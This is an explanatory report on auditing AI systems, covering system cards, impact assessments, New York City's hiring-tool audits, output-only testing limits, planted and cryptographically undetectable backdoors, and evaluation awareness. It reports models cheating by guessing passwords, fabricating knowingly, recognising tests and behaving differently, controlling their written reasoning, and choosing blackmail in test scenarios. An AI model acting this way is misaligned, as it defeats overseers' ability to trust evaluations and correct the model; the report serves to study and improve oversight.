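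Finally, a document can be accurate when written and become outdated when the system changes. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Two days later, the *System Card* (2026) for those models had a changelog. According to the changelog, the previous version had described the initial form of the company's safeguards on the development of frontier language models, so the safeguards had apparently changed within those two days. The parameters may well have stayed the same, but safeguards also affect how a system responds.

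Anthropic at least recorded the revision. All 13 companies in the transparency index published a change log, but six of them, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, did not disclose how they number and retire model versions. Customers of those six may struggle to tell whether a document describes the version they are using.

A document can also become less accurate even if the system doesn't change. Vadlamani and colleagues note that the data a system receives may shift after release, and that its users may change their behaviour in response to it. Suppose Calder closes an office near the screening company and hundreds of its former staff apply for jobs. The model's parameters haven't changed, but the preference now affects far more decisions than anyone would have predicted from earlier tests.

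### What a document can reveal before anyone tests the model

Reading a model's documentation is still one of the easiest ways to find out where a problem might be, because good documentation narrows down what to test.

A datasheet can expose a flawed data source. If the screening company had written one, it would have had to record who made the past hiring decisions. A careful reader might then have noticed that many of those managers came from the same firm, and tested whether the model favoured that firm. Real model cards sometimes contain similar warnings. Liang and colleagues quote one whose author had continued training BERT, an older Google language model, and warned that the new model might have the same biases. Anyone who knows about a fault in BERT can look for it in the newer model.

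A description of training can show that the developer rewarded the wrong thing. Anthropic's disclosure about its computer tasks alerts customers that a model may guess passwords, which few of them would have thought to test for. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the company temporarily removed the faulty tasks from future training and added others that discourage cheating.

Test reports can show what nobody tested. Anthropic's September card lists blind spots in its automated behavioural audit, in which one AI model questions another and grades the answers. They include very long tasks, impossible tasks, situations with several AI agents and behaviour that varies with the language of the conversation. The commentary adds an important one, that the models doing the questioning and grading were themselves versions of Claude. For the screening model, a report that covered only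 names and pronouns would show that nobody had checked the effect of former employers.

All of these are leads for an inspector to follow up, since documents alone can't show what the model learned.

### What a system card reports about internals

The September card also includes about four pages on the model's activations, titled "White-box analyses of model internals", in a part on how reliable the alignment assessment is. These analyses mainly check the behavioural tests, which would be misleading if the model behaved well only because it recognised them as tests. The check matters more for this model than for most because Anthropic found the model among the most capable it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

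*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports analyses that found problems similar to those in other recent Claude models. These included evaluation awareness that the model did not put into words and "knowing fabrication", in which the model makes something up even though its internal state indicates that it knows better.

Anthropic had already used this kind of evidence for Claude Mythos Preview, which it released in April 2026. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* explains that the company looked in the activations for signs that the model had recognised a test without mentioning it, then suppressed those signs and checked whether the model's behaviour changed. Suppressing them makes the evidence much stronger, because it tests whether they affect what the model does.

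Readers can't reproduce any of this on Claude, because Anthropic has not released the parameters and its online service does not provide activations. They have to trust how Anthropic decided what to look for, interpreted the signals and chose which results to publish.

The behavioural results are easier to check, but only in part. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, some on Mythos 5.1 or on safeguard-free versions that ordinary customers can't use. When Fable 5.1's safeguards block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer instead. According to the commentary, Fable's results on cybersecurity tasks therefore look almost the same as those of Opus 4.8. A customer who repeated those tests through the public service would mostly be measuring Opus 4.8.

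Researchers could apply the same methods to a model with public parameters, such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro. That would help them judge how well the methods work in general, but it would not confirm what Anthropic found in Mythos 5.1.

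## What impact assessments examine

An impact assessment covers a system's purpose, the people it may affect, the data it will process and the safeguards around it. The organisation supplies this information itself, so the assessment depends on what its staff already know about the model.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Since 2020, Canadian federal departments have had to assess systems that make or support administrative decisions, such as whether someone gets a benefit. They fill in an online questionnaire at the design stage and again before the system goes live, and must publish the final version. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current form has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The sample questions below paraphrase the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

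| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Sample question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Is the area under intense public scrutiny? |
| System | 9 | 17 | Who developed the system? |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Will it be difficult to interpret or explain? |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | Does the decision concern health, benefits or jobs? |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Can the department reverse the effects? |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Does the system use personal information? |
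| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Did you consult the clients most affected? |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 | Can clients challenge the decision? |

The first six areas produce a risk score, R, with a maximum of 169. The last two produce a mitigation score with a maximum of 77. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, which takes 62 points, the form deducts 15% from R:

score = 100 × R / 169, or 100 × 0.85R / 169 with the deduction

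A score of up to 25% puts a project in Level I (little or no impact), up to 50% in Level II, up to 75% in Level III, and anything higher in Level IV. A project with 48 risk points scores 28%, which is Level II, but 62 mitigation points would lower its score to 24%, which is Level I. Higher levels have stricter requirements, including peer review and more human involvement in decisions.

Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. On a risk question, a danger that nobody has investigated can therefore receive the same score as no danger.

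Some questions encourage departments to test the model. They cover whether its inputs could be proxies for protected characteristics such as race, and whether the department has compared the system's performance across groups. But the department reports the results itself and has to produce evidence only on request. If it bought the system, it may have little evidence beyond the developer's documentation.

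One question in the 2025 wording is whether the system considers only information relevant to the decision. This question matches the fault in the Calder model almost exactly. The screening company would still answer yes in good faith, because it could answer correctly only after an investigation that the form does not require.

### A worked score

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how the scoring works in practice. The department used an older version of the form, 0.10.0, to assess a model for unemployment benefits. New information about claimants leads to around 300,000 recalculations a year. The model, a random forest, combines the predictions of many decision trees to predict whether a recalculation will raise a benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the cases where the model predicts no change.

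The maximums in this table come from an older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat guidance, which appears to match that version of the form.

| Area | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 2 | 27 |
| System | 0 | 0 |
| Algorithm | 0 | 6 |
| Decision | 1 | 7 |
| Impact | 9 | 42 |
| Data | 18 | 44 |
| Total | 30 | 126 |

The score was 30 out of 126, or 23.8%, which is Level I. The department earned 29 of 46 mitigation points, or 63%, which was too few for a deduction. At Level I, the department didn't need a peer review or a notice telling claimants about the system.

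Employment and Social Development Canada had assessed a nearly identical task with version 0.9.1 of the form. That assessment scored only 27 points but was placed in Level II, presumably because the older form had a lower maximum. Level II required a plain-language notice and either a review by at least one outside expert or a similar check. In the earlier assessment, the department said the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation, which added three points. It answered no to that question in the later assessment. If a yes was still worth three points, it would have raised the later total to 33, or 26.2%, and put the project in Level II.

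The later assessment gives only one figure for how well the model works, saying that it identifies claims with no change "at a rate of 90%". The earlier one gives the same figure and adds that only about 10% of claims were likely to change. The 90% can be read in two ways, and the score is the same under both. If it is the share of "no change" predictions that are correct, labelling every claim "no change" would do equally well. If it is the share of unchanged claims that the model identifies, it doesn't show how many underpaid claimants the model misses. The earlier assessment puts the median loss to such a claimant at $300 and the average at $900.

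### European assessments and Colorado's repeal

Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. The organisation must describe the processing and its purpose, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. If the risk would remain high despite those measures, the organisation must consult the data protection authority, which can ban the processing. A company that screened applicants in the EU with the Calder model would almost certainly need such an assessment.

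A private employer that uses AI to hire its own staff would probably not need to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act. Article 27 covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It is due to apply along with the Act's other high-risk duties.

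An organisation covered by Article 27 describes how it will use the system, for how long and how often, and which groups the system may affect. It also sets out the likely harms, how humans will oversee the system, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It relies on information from the system's provider to identify the harms, and the article does not require it to test the model. It can reuse the relevant parts of a data protection assessment.

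The European assessments do not produce a score like Canada's. An organisation must notify the market surveillance authority of its Article 27 results, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), from a Spanish consumer federation, calls for authorities that can step in before harm occurs and for ways to hold organisations to their own findings. The Government of the Netherlands (2024) piloted a similar assessment and recommended more exchange between public bodies, for instance where several municipalities use the same algorithm. This would also help reveal hidden defects, since one municipality may notice a problem the others have missed.

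Colorado passed a law requiring impact assessments from companies that use high-risk AI systems, but repealed it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) lists impact assessments among the duties that the new law eliminates. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). It still requires transparency and documentation when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision about a consumer.

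### The algorithm that predicted cost

An American case shows what an assessment of purpose might achieve. Hospitals and insurers used an algorithm to choose patients for programmes offering extra support for complex health needs. It ranked patients by how much their care was likely to cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, a study of about 50,000 Black and white patients at one large hospital. The hospital used an algorithm to score patients by their predicted cost, and automatically considered those in the top 3% for a care programme. At that threshold, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted cost about equally well for both groups. But the health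 system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so predicted cost understated Black patients' needs.

To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a selection without the gap by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Changing what the model predicts achieves part of this increase. In models the researchers trained themselves, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also worked with the developer on a version that combined cost and health, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

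Canada's questionnaire would probably not have caught the problem by itself. A hospital could truthfully answer that the algorithm ignored race. If it compared predicted with actual costs across groups, it would find no disparity. The question about proxies might have led someone to examine past spending, which was among the inputs, more closely. But the 2025 wording contains no question about whether the model predicts the right thing.

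The form requires a description of the model and the criteria it applies, and an honest answer would have mentioned cost. A doctor or patient who read it could have objected that poorer access to care also lowers costs. Whether anyone raised that objection would have depended on who read the assessment.

The researchers had the algorithm's scores, its input data, its prediction target, and records of each patient's race, later costs and later health. They did not need its parameters. In Casper and colleagues' terms, this was black-box access with substantial outside-the-box information. Testing the algorithm on invented patients would have been less useful, because they have no later health outcomes to compare with the scores.

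This is the best argument for impact assessments. Complete access to the internals could have confirmed that the algorithm predicted cost very well, but not whether a hospital should allocate care by predicted cost. Assessors ask that question before anyone depends on the system, when the target is still easy to change. Their findings can also lead an organisation to abandon a system whose purpose is indefensible, however well the model works.

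### What happens in practice

The findings of an impact assessment depend heavily on whether the form prompts people to think of the right harm. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, had 38 students complete one of three forms, from the Canadian government, Microsoft and a US government council, for an imagined video chatbot. For half of the teams, the chatbot interviewed job applicants. Afterwards, half of the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent to protect, and more students proposed specific remedies than before.

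Their new concerns closely matched the forms they had used. Only five students listed stereotyping as a top concern, and all five had used Microsoft's form. Several who used the American form worried about children, which only that form mentioned. The study was small and had no group that discussed the chatbot without a form, so some of the change may have come from the discussion. Still, it suggests that people are unlikely to think of Calder if their form has no question about former employers.

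Few completed assessments are public. In *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024), the World Privacy Forum counted 22 in Canada by August 2024, more than four years after the requirement began. Nearly half concerned the immigration department, and an official acknowledged that their quality varied. European organisations generally don't have to publish their data protection assessments, which makes those harder to study.

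*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed a separate federal register of 409 AI systems that Canada released in November 2025. Comparing 409 with 22 would not give a compliance rate, because the register includes early experiments and 86% of its systems are for internal use. *Bureaucratic Silences* found that the entries favoured technical descriptions and left out much of the human judgement, training and handling of uncertainty that the systems require.

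The unemployment-benefit assessment shows how little a published form can contain. The department pasted the same two sentences about reducing the backlog into six answers, including those explaining why the effects on people's rights and equality would be minimal. It answered that the system connects to other IT systems, but later that it uses its information in a closed system with no connection to any other. It also said the algorithm would not be difficult to explain, although the system could not produce reasons for its decisions. The start page for this version, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, gives a minimum completion time of 35 minutes.

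Evidence that assessments change real systems is scarce. The mitigation score rose by two points between the department's two assessments, one for presenting the project to an architecture review board and one for removing identifying details from the data, but neither step concerned the model's errors. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, Ashar, Ginena and colleagues drew on 107 private-sector assessments with people who build recommendation, personalisation and subscription systems, and warned that the lack of an industry-wide standard threatens the assessments' usefulness. Young and Kneese (2025), in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, describe a community-based assessment of a computer-vision pilot in San José, California. They consider how an organisation responds to the evidence to be the most important question.

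Independent review would catch some of the weaker answers. Canada requires it from Level II upwards, but the department's own answers set the level and so determine whether they are reviewed. According to the Government of Canada (2025) guide to the process, reviewers examine the assessment and its supporting documents. They could spot the contradiction about connected systems or ask what the 90% figure means, but finding something like the Calder preference would require testing the model itself.

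## Audits that see only a model's outputs

Auditors can often examine only a system's outputs. The longest public record of such audits comes from New York City, which has enforced a law on bias in hiring tools since July 2023.

### New York City's bias audits

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

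The central figure in the audit is the impact ratio. The auditor works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool selects, and divides it by the rate of the most selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the screening company, and its model selects 40 of the men and 28 of the women. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.28, so the impact ratio for women is 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

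Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. In a worked example in the city's rules, women as a whole have a ratio of 0.979 and no racial group falls below 0.84, but Native American women have a ratio of 0.789. The tool selected seven of the 17 Native American women, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90. Because small groups give unstable results, auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In this example they could drop three of the 14 combined groups, so nobody would check how the tool treats the people in them.

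Even with 100 people per group, the 12-point gap between men (40%) and women (28%) has a margin of error of about 13 points at 95% confidence, so it could be due to chance. With 1,000 people per group, the margin would be about four points. The city does not require auditors to report a margin of error.

The law also doesn't set a pass mark. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, confirms that employers don't have to take any specific action in response to the results, although other discrimination laws still apply. Many people compare the ratio with 0.8, following the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb from federal guidelines under which a lower ratio is a reason to investigate.

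The federal guidelines may not last much longer. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The National Law Review reported in July that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to rescind parts of them, with final action projected for November 2026. New York's impact ratio would survive a repeal because the city's own rules define it.

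In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) point out that the rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor can calculate every required figure from a spreadsheet of past applicants without running the model. The spreadsheet may combine data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of job, so a disparity at one employer can fail to show up in the combined figures.

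The required calculations would also miss the Calder preference in most cases. If Calder employs the same mix of people as the applicants' other former employers, favouring its staff leaves every ratio close to 1. If Calder's staff are mostly men, the ratio for women falls, but the audit does not show that the preference for Calder staff is the cause.

### The compliance record

Few employers have published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both.

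A missing report doesn't prove an employer broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law could therefore apply to one employer but not to another that uses the same model, and an outsider can't see how much weight either gives the model's output. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

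The 386 published impact ratios are weak evidence about hiring tools in the city as a whole. Only nine were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, if not most, fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. *Null Compliance* also describes an employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8. Employers have a motive to withhold such results, because a poor ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination, and the damages could far exceed the fine for publishing nothing.

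The city did little to check the reports that did appear. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement up to June that year. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls to the city's complaints hotline, and 75% never reached the agency.

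Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication. The agency accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. The agency may still become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its early priorities.

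These are mostly failures of the law's design and enforcement. An honest auditor with enough representative data can still establish whether a tool selects men more often than women. Showing from outputs alone that a tool almost never behaves in a certain way is much harder.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a chatbot reveals a customer's personal data. The auditor runs n tests and sees no leak. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the results:

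(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time, so the auditor can rule out those rates with 95% confidence.

After 3,000 clean tests, the chatbot could still fail once in every 1,000 conversations. If it has a million conversations a day, that would be 1,000 leaks a day. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million, the auditor would need three million clean tests.

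Even this limit assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. If the person or program grading the answers notices only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. Repetitive tests also weaken it. If an auditor writes 30 questions and rewords each one 100 times, the 3,000 results may provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests, for which the limit is 10%.

The most doubtful assumption is usually that the test inputs resemble real use. Say the Calder model wrongly offers an interview to half of the unsuitable applicants who mention the firm. In the auditor's test set, such applicants make up one application in 10,000, so the failure rate is one in 20,000. The auditor then has an 86% chance of seeing no failure in 3,000 tests, in which case it would report a failure rate of at most one in 1,000. But the screening company is close to a Calder office, and these applicants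 make up one in 25 of its real applications. The actual failure rate is 2%, or 20 times the reported maximum.

An auditor can correct for the difference between the test inputs and real use, but this raises the limit on the failure rate. If no type of input is more than w times as common in real use as in the tests, the limit after n clean tests becomes 3w/n. In the example w is 400, so 3,000 clean tests show only that the failure rate is below 40%. If some type of input occurs in real use but never in the tests, w is infinite and the formula gives no limit.

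Sampling from the system's own records keeps w close to 1, at least until the applicants or their habits change. Such changes are one reason Vadlamani and colleagues want audits to continue after release. They propose treating an audit as a statistical problem in which the auditor uses new data to keep estimating the risk that a system violates a stated requirement.

Sometimes the difference between tests and real use is deliberate. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Vadlamani and colleagues mention the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions when it detected an official test.

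### Trading access for data and computing power

Developers often refuse to let outsiders see a model's internals, to protect trade secrets. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, November 2026) presents a way to measure whether auditors can make up for this lack of access with more queries or more computing power.

They simulated the auditor with a small neural network, which received information about a model and learned to answer a question about it. They then varied three things:

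- access, from the model's final prediction, through the raw score behind it, to the activations of layers further and further from the output
- data, meaning the number of queries
- computing power, measured by the number of parameters in the auditor network

They ran every combination 64 times and drew contour lines through the combinations that worked equally well. If a line connects an auditor with deep access and few queries to one with shallow access and many queries, then more queries can make up for shallower access on that task.

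In the first task, the auditor network estimated a model's fairness gap, defined as the difference between two groups in the share that receives a positive prediction. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data with five inputs, one of which was group membership. During training, they penalised unequal treatment in some classifiers and rewarded it in others to produce a wide range of gaps. They gave the auditor network between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group, and tested it on classifiers that were new to it.

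| What the auditor network got more of | Fall in its average error |
|---|---|
| Queries, if it had at least 10,000 parameters | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Computing power | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Access to internals | 0.01 to 0.03 |

An error of 0.10 is ten percentage points, so extra queries could make a substantial difference. Extra access made little difference because the gap is the difference between two averages of the outputs, so the outputs already contain everything the auditor needs. The result for computing power is probably less relevant to real audits, because a human auditor can subtract one average from the other, whereas the network had to learn how to estimate the gap from examples.

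The second task was about dishonest developers. The screening company, for example, could delete any mention of Calder from the auditor's applications before passing them to the model. The auditor would compare applications with and without the Calder line, get identical answers, and conclude that the line made no difference.

Goyal and colleagues created a similar deception with 1,500 small classifiers. Half of the time, the simulated developer returned the model's actual response. Otherwise, it returned the model's response to a different input, the closest one that received the opposite prediction with similar confidence. The auditor network had to identify the substituted responses.

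They measured its success by AUROC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case (here, a substituted response) higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. With predictions alone, the AUROC stayed near 0.50 however many queries or parameters the auditor network had, because a "yes" on its own does not show which input produced it.

Access to the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and adding the layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, plausibly because it preserves details of the input that later layers discard. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but a larger auditor network rarely helped.

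These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, which is too low to accuse a developer of cheating based on a single response. A real auditor might do better by asking related questions and checking whether the answers are consistent, while the simulated auditor judged each response separately. However, the simulated developer supplied genuine activations from the wrong input and did not try to forge any. Goyal and colleagues expect forging activations across several layers to be harder than changing an answer, but they did not test this.

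Access to internals also mattered most in their third task, detecting lies by language models. They conclude that rules on auditing should specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit. The exact figures from classifiers with five inputs are unlikely to carry over to a large language model, but the reason for the contrast should still apply. More queries help when the audit's answer is an average of the outputs, but they help little when the outputs themselves may be false.

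### Backdoors that no test can find

A backdoor is a more extreme problem for an auditor, because someone has designed it to stay inactive during tests. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They also describe backdoors that need two triggers at once, such as signs that a piece of code is American and the name of a particular company. A developer's own tests would be unlikely to include both.

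An auditor might still find such a backdoor with enough luck or effort. But in the 2022 paper *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that some backdoors are undetectable in the cryptographic sense, meaning that finding them would take an infeasible amount of computation.

If secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security assumes, a dishonest developer can take any classifier and make a second version with a backdoor. Someone with the secret key can then change how the second version classifies an input by altering the input slightly. An inspector who sees only outputs and lacks the key can query both versions for as long as is practical without finding an input on which they differ.

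The result for inspectors with full internal access is narrower. It covers a training method called random Fourier features, in which the first layer's weights are random and training adjusts only the final layer. The developer uses clean data and follows the training procedure correctly, but secretly tampers with the random weights. An inspector who has every parameter and all the training data still cannot feasibly tell the model from a clean one. This proof assumes that continuous learning with errors, a problem closely related to those behind some quantum-resistant encryption, is too hard to solve in practice.

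The theorem implies that no feasible number of queries can give an output-only audit evidence against this kind of backdoor. The 3/n limit remains correct, since the model works normally on practically every ordinary input, but it doesn't help when an attacker chooses the input.

The two results are less discouraging for internal inspection. Under the general result, someone who reads the parameters might still notice the part of the model that checks for the key. The narrower result rules out a method that finds every backdoor in every kind of model, but its proof does not extend to large language models, where training adjusts all the layers. Neither result applies to accidental defects such as the Calder preference, which an ordinary word triggers and nobody has tried to hide.

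In 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic backdoors into transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. An inspector without the key cannot trigger these backdoors, even with access to all the model's parameters. The inspector might still notice that a backdoor is there, because the researchers acknowledged that their design is not completely undetectable to someone examining the model's internals. Detecting the backdoor would be useful even if nobody could work out what it does.

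Also in 2024, Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two other colleagues showed that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The user gives the model several randomised versions of the original input and combines the answers, so the attacker's prepared input never reaches the model intact. This requires only output access, but it works only if the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern, for example if they are close to a linear function of the inputs. Hiring decisions and written answers are unlikely to follow such a pattern.

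Paul Christiano and colleagues (2024) proved that a defender can feasibly catch the trigger when someone uses it, provided that the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger and the model belongs to an efficiently learnable class. Efficiently learnable roughly means that an algorithm can reconstruct such a model from a manageable number of examples. For general programs of moderate size, they proved under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient defence exists. It is unclear where large language models fall between these two cases.

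Examining the finished model may not be enough, so Banerjee and Aarne also recommend protecting the computers used for training, keeping tamper-proof records, checking the training data and monitoring the model in use. Checking the data would not have exposed the backdoor in the random-features proof, because the data was clean. An inspector would have had to supply the random numbers or verify where they came from.

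### Which claims outputs can settle

Output-only audits can settle claims about rates if the sample is large and representative and the answers come from the model the company actually uses. An auditor who receives only predictions can't assume that they came from that model. The auditor may not need to study activations to check this, and could ask to run the model directly instead of sending questions through the developer.

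Outputs can also prove that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. They support claims about how the model tends to behave only under conditions similar to those tested. An auditor who reports no failures should also report the number of tests and the upper limit they place on the failure rate.

Output tests can at most put an upper bound on how often a hidden property affects ordinary use; they cannot show that a model has no such property. The bound is useful for accidental defects such as the Calder preference, but not for a fault that appears only when someone uses a secret key, or only when the model does not detect that it is being tested.

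## Testing models that recognise tests, and reading their written reasoning

An auditor who tests a model thoroughly can still get a misleading result if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Seth and Sankarapu rest their case against purely behavioural evidence on this possibility. Their argument has four steps:

1. An auditor wants to know whether a model has a harmful tendency, and has only a record of how it behaved in tests.
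2. A model without the tendency behaves well in every test.
3. A model that has the tendency, but recognises every test and hides it, also behaves well in every test.
4. The two records look the same, so the auditor can't tell from the record which kind of model produced it.

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, shows how little the auditor has learned:

odds of hiding after the tests = odds before × P(clean record if hiding) / P(clean record if harmless)

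Both probabilities are 1, so the odds don't change. An auditor who began with odds of one to nine that the model was hiding something would still have those odds after a million clean tests. The tests would rule out only a model that shows the tendency openly.

Step 3 assumes that the model recognises every test. Suppose instead that it recognises 99% of tests and misbehaves in half of the rest. It misbehaves in 0.5% of all tests, so by the 3/n rule, about 600 tests with no misbehaviour would rule out such a model with 95% confidence. If it recognises 99.99% of tests, the auditor needs about 60,000.

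To misbehave only when it is not being tested, a model also has to recognise real use. *A framework for eval awareness* notes that a model with good strategic reasoning may still be safe if it recognises tests well but real use badly. A model that misbehaves only when it is sure nobody is testing it will not misbehave if it can never be sure.

Finally, the argument assumes that hiding a tendency leaves no other trace. Seth and Sankarapu reply that trying harder to draw the tendency out doesn't help, because a model that suppresses it will leave the same record. That is true of a model that suppresses the tendency under every condition the auditor tries, but whether real models can do this is an empirical question.

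### How well models recognise tests

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell tests from real conversations. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, the best models reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.77 on chats, while humans reached 0.81. The models came closer to human performance on transcripts of AI agents at work, where humans scored 0.996.

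*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) looked for three signs of evaluation awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. One is "metagaming", which Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario's story.

| Sign | Real ChatGPT conversations | Tests |
|---|---|---|
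| GPT-5.2 labels the transcript a test when asked | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The written reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests |
| The written reasoning contains metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76% |

The tests were easy to spot mainly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mislabelled seemed to involve users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

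The first row shows that the transcripts contain enough clues, but not that the model noticed them while working, because Williams and colleagues gave each finished transcript to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it directly. The other two rows are closer to what an auditor wants to know, but they count only what the model wrote down.

Recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* found that test awareness changed how models handled harmful requests and stereotypes, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. *Gram* (2026), a Google DeepMind study of sabotage by AI agents, found that Gemini models sometimes misbehaved more when they suspected a test, because they reasoned that simulated actions had no consequences. A model can therefore behave worse in a test than it would in real use.

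*Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*, a 2026 paper from the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, tested whether knowledge of how safety tests are designed changes a model's results. The researchers further trained three open models on about 106 million tokens of text describing how people design these tests. The text covered seven typical features, including ethical dilemmas and placeholder names, but contained no test questions and did not describe how a model should behave.

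Two of the three models then scored consistently safer. The largest changes were in Nvidia's Nemotron 49B. Its harmful-action rate fell from 56.3% to 3.2% in scenarios that tempt an AI agent to do something harmful, such as blackmail. Its refusal rate rose from 9.9% to 31.0% on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents. Training on unrelated text had no comparable effect. The third model, GLM 4.7 Flash, had mixed results and lost some of its general ability.

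The improvement persisted in answers whose reasoning never mentioned a test. If recognition caused the improvement, an auditor who discards every transcript in which the model mentions being tested would still get scores that are too favourable.

But the experiment doesn't prove that it is. The models may have just become more cautious. Nemotron also refused more harmless requests, 12.3% compared with 4.5% before, which suggests at least some general caution. The researchers did not test the models under conditions resembling real use, where a model that was gaming the tests would return to its old behaviour and a more cautious one would not. They also used far more concentrated material than ordinary training data contains, so the effect on commercial models is probably smaller.

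### Replaying real conversations

A developer can avoid many of the clues by testing a model on conversations that real users have already had. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company does this:
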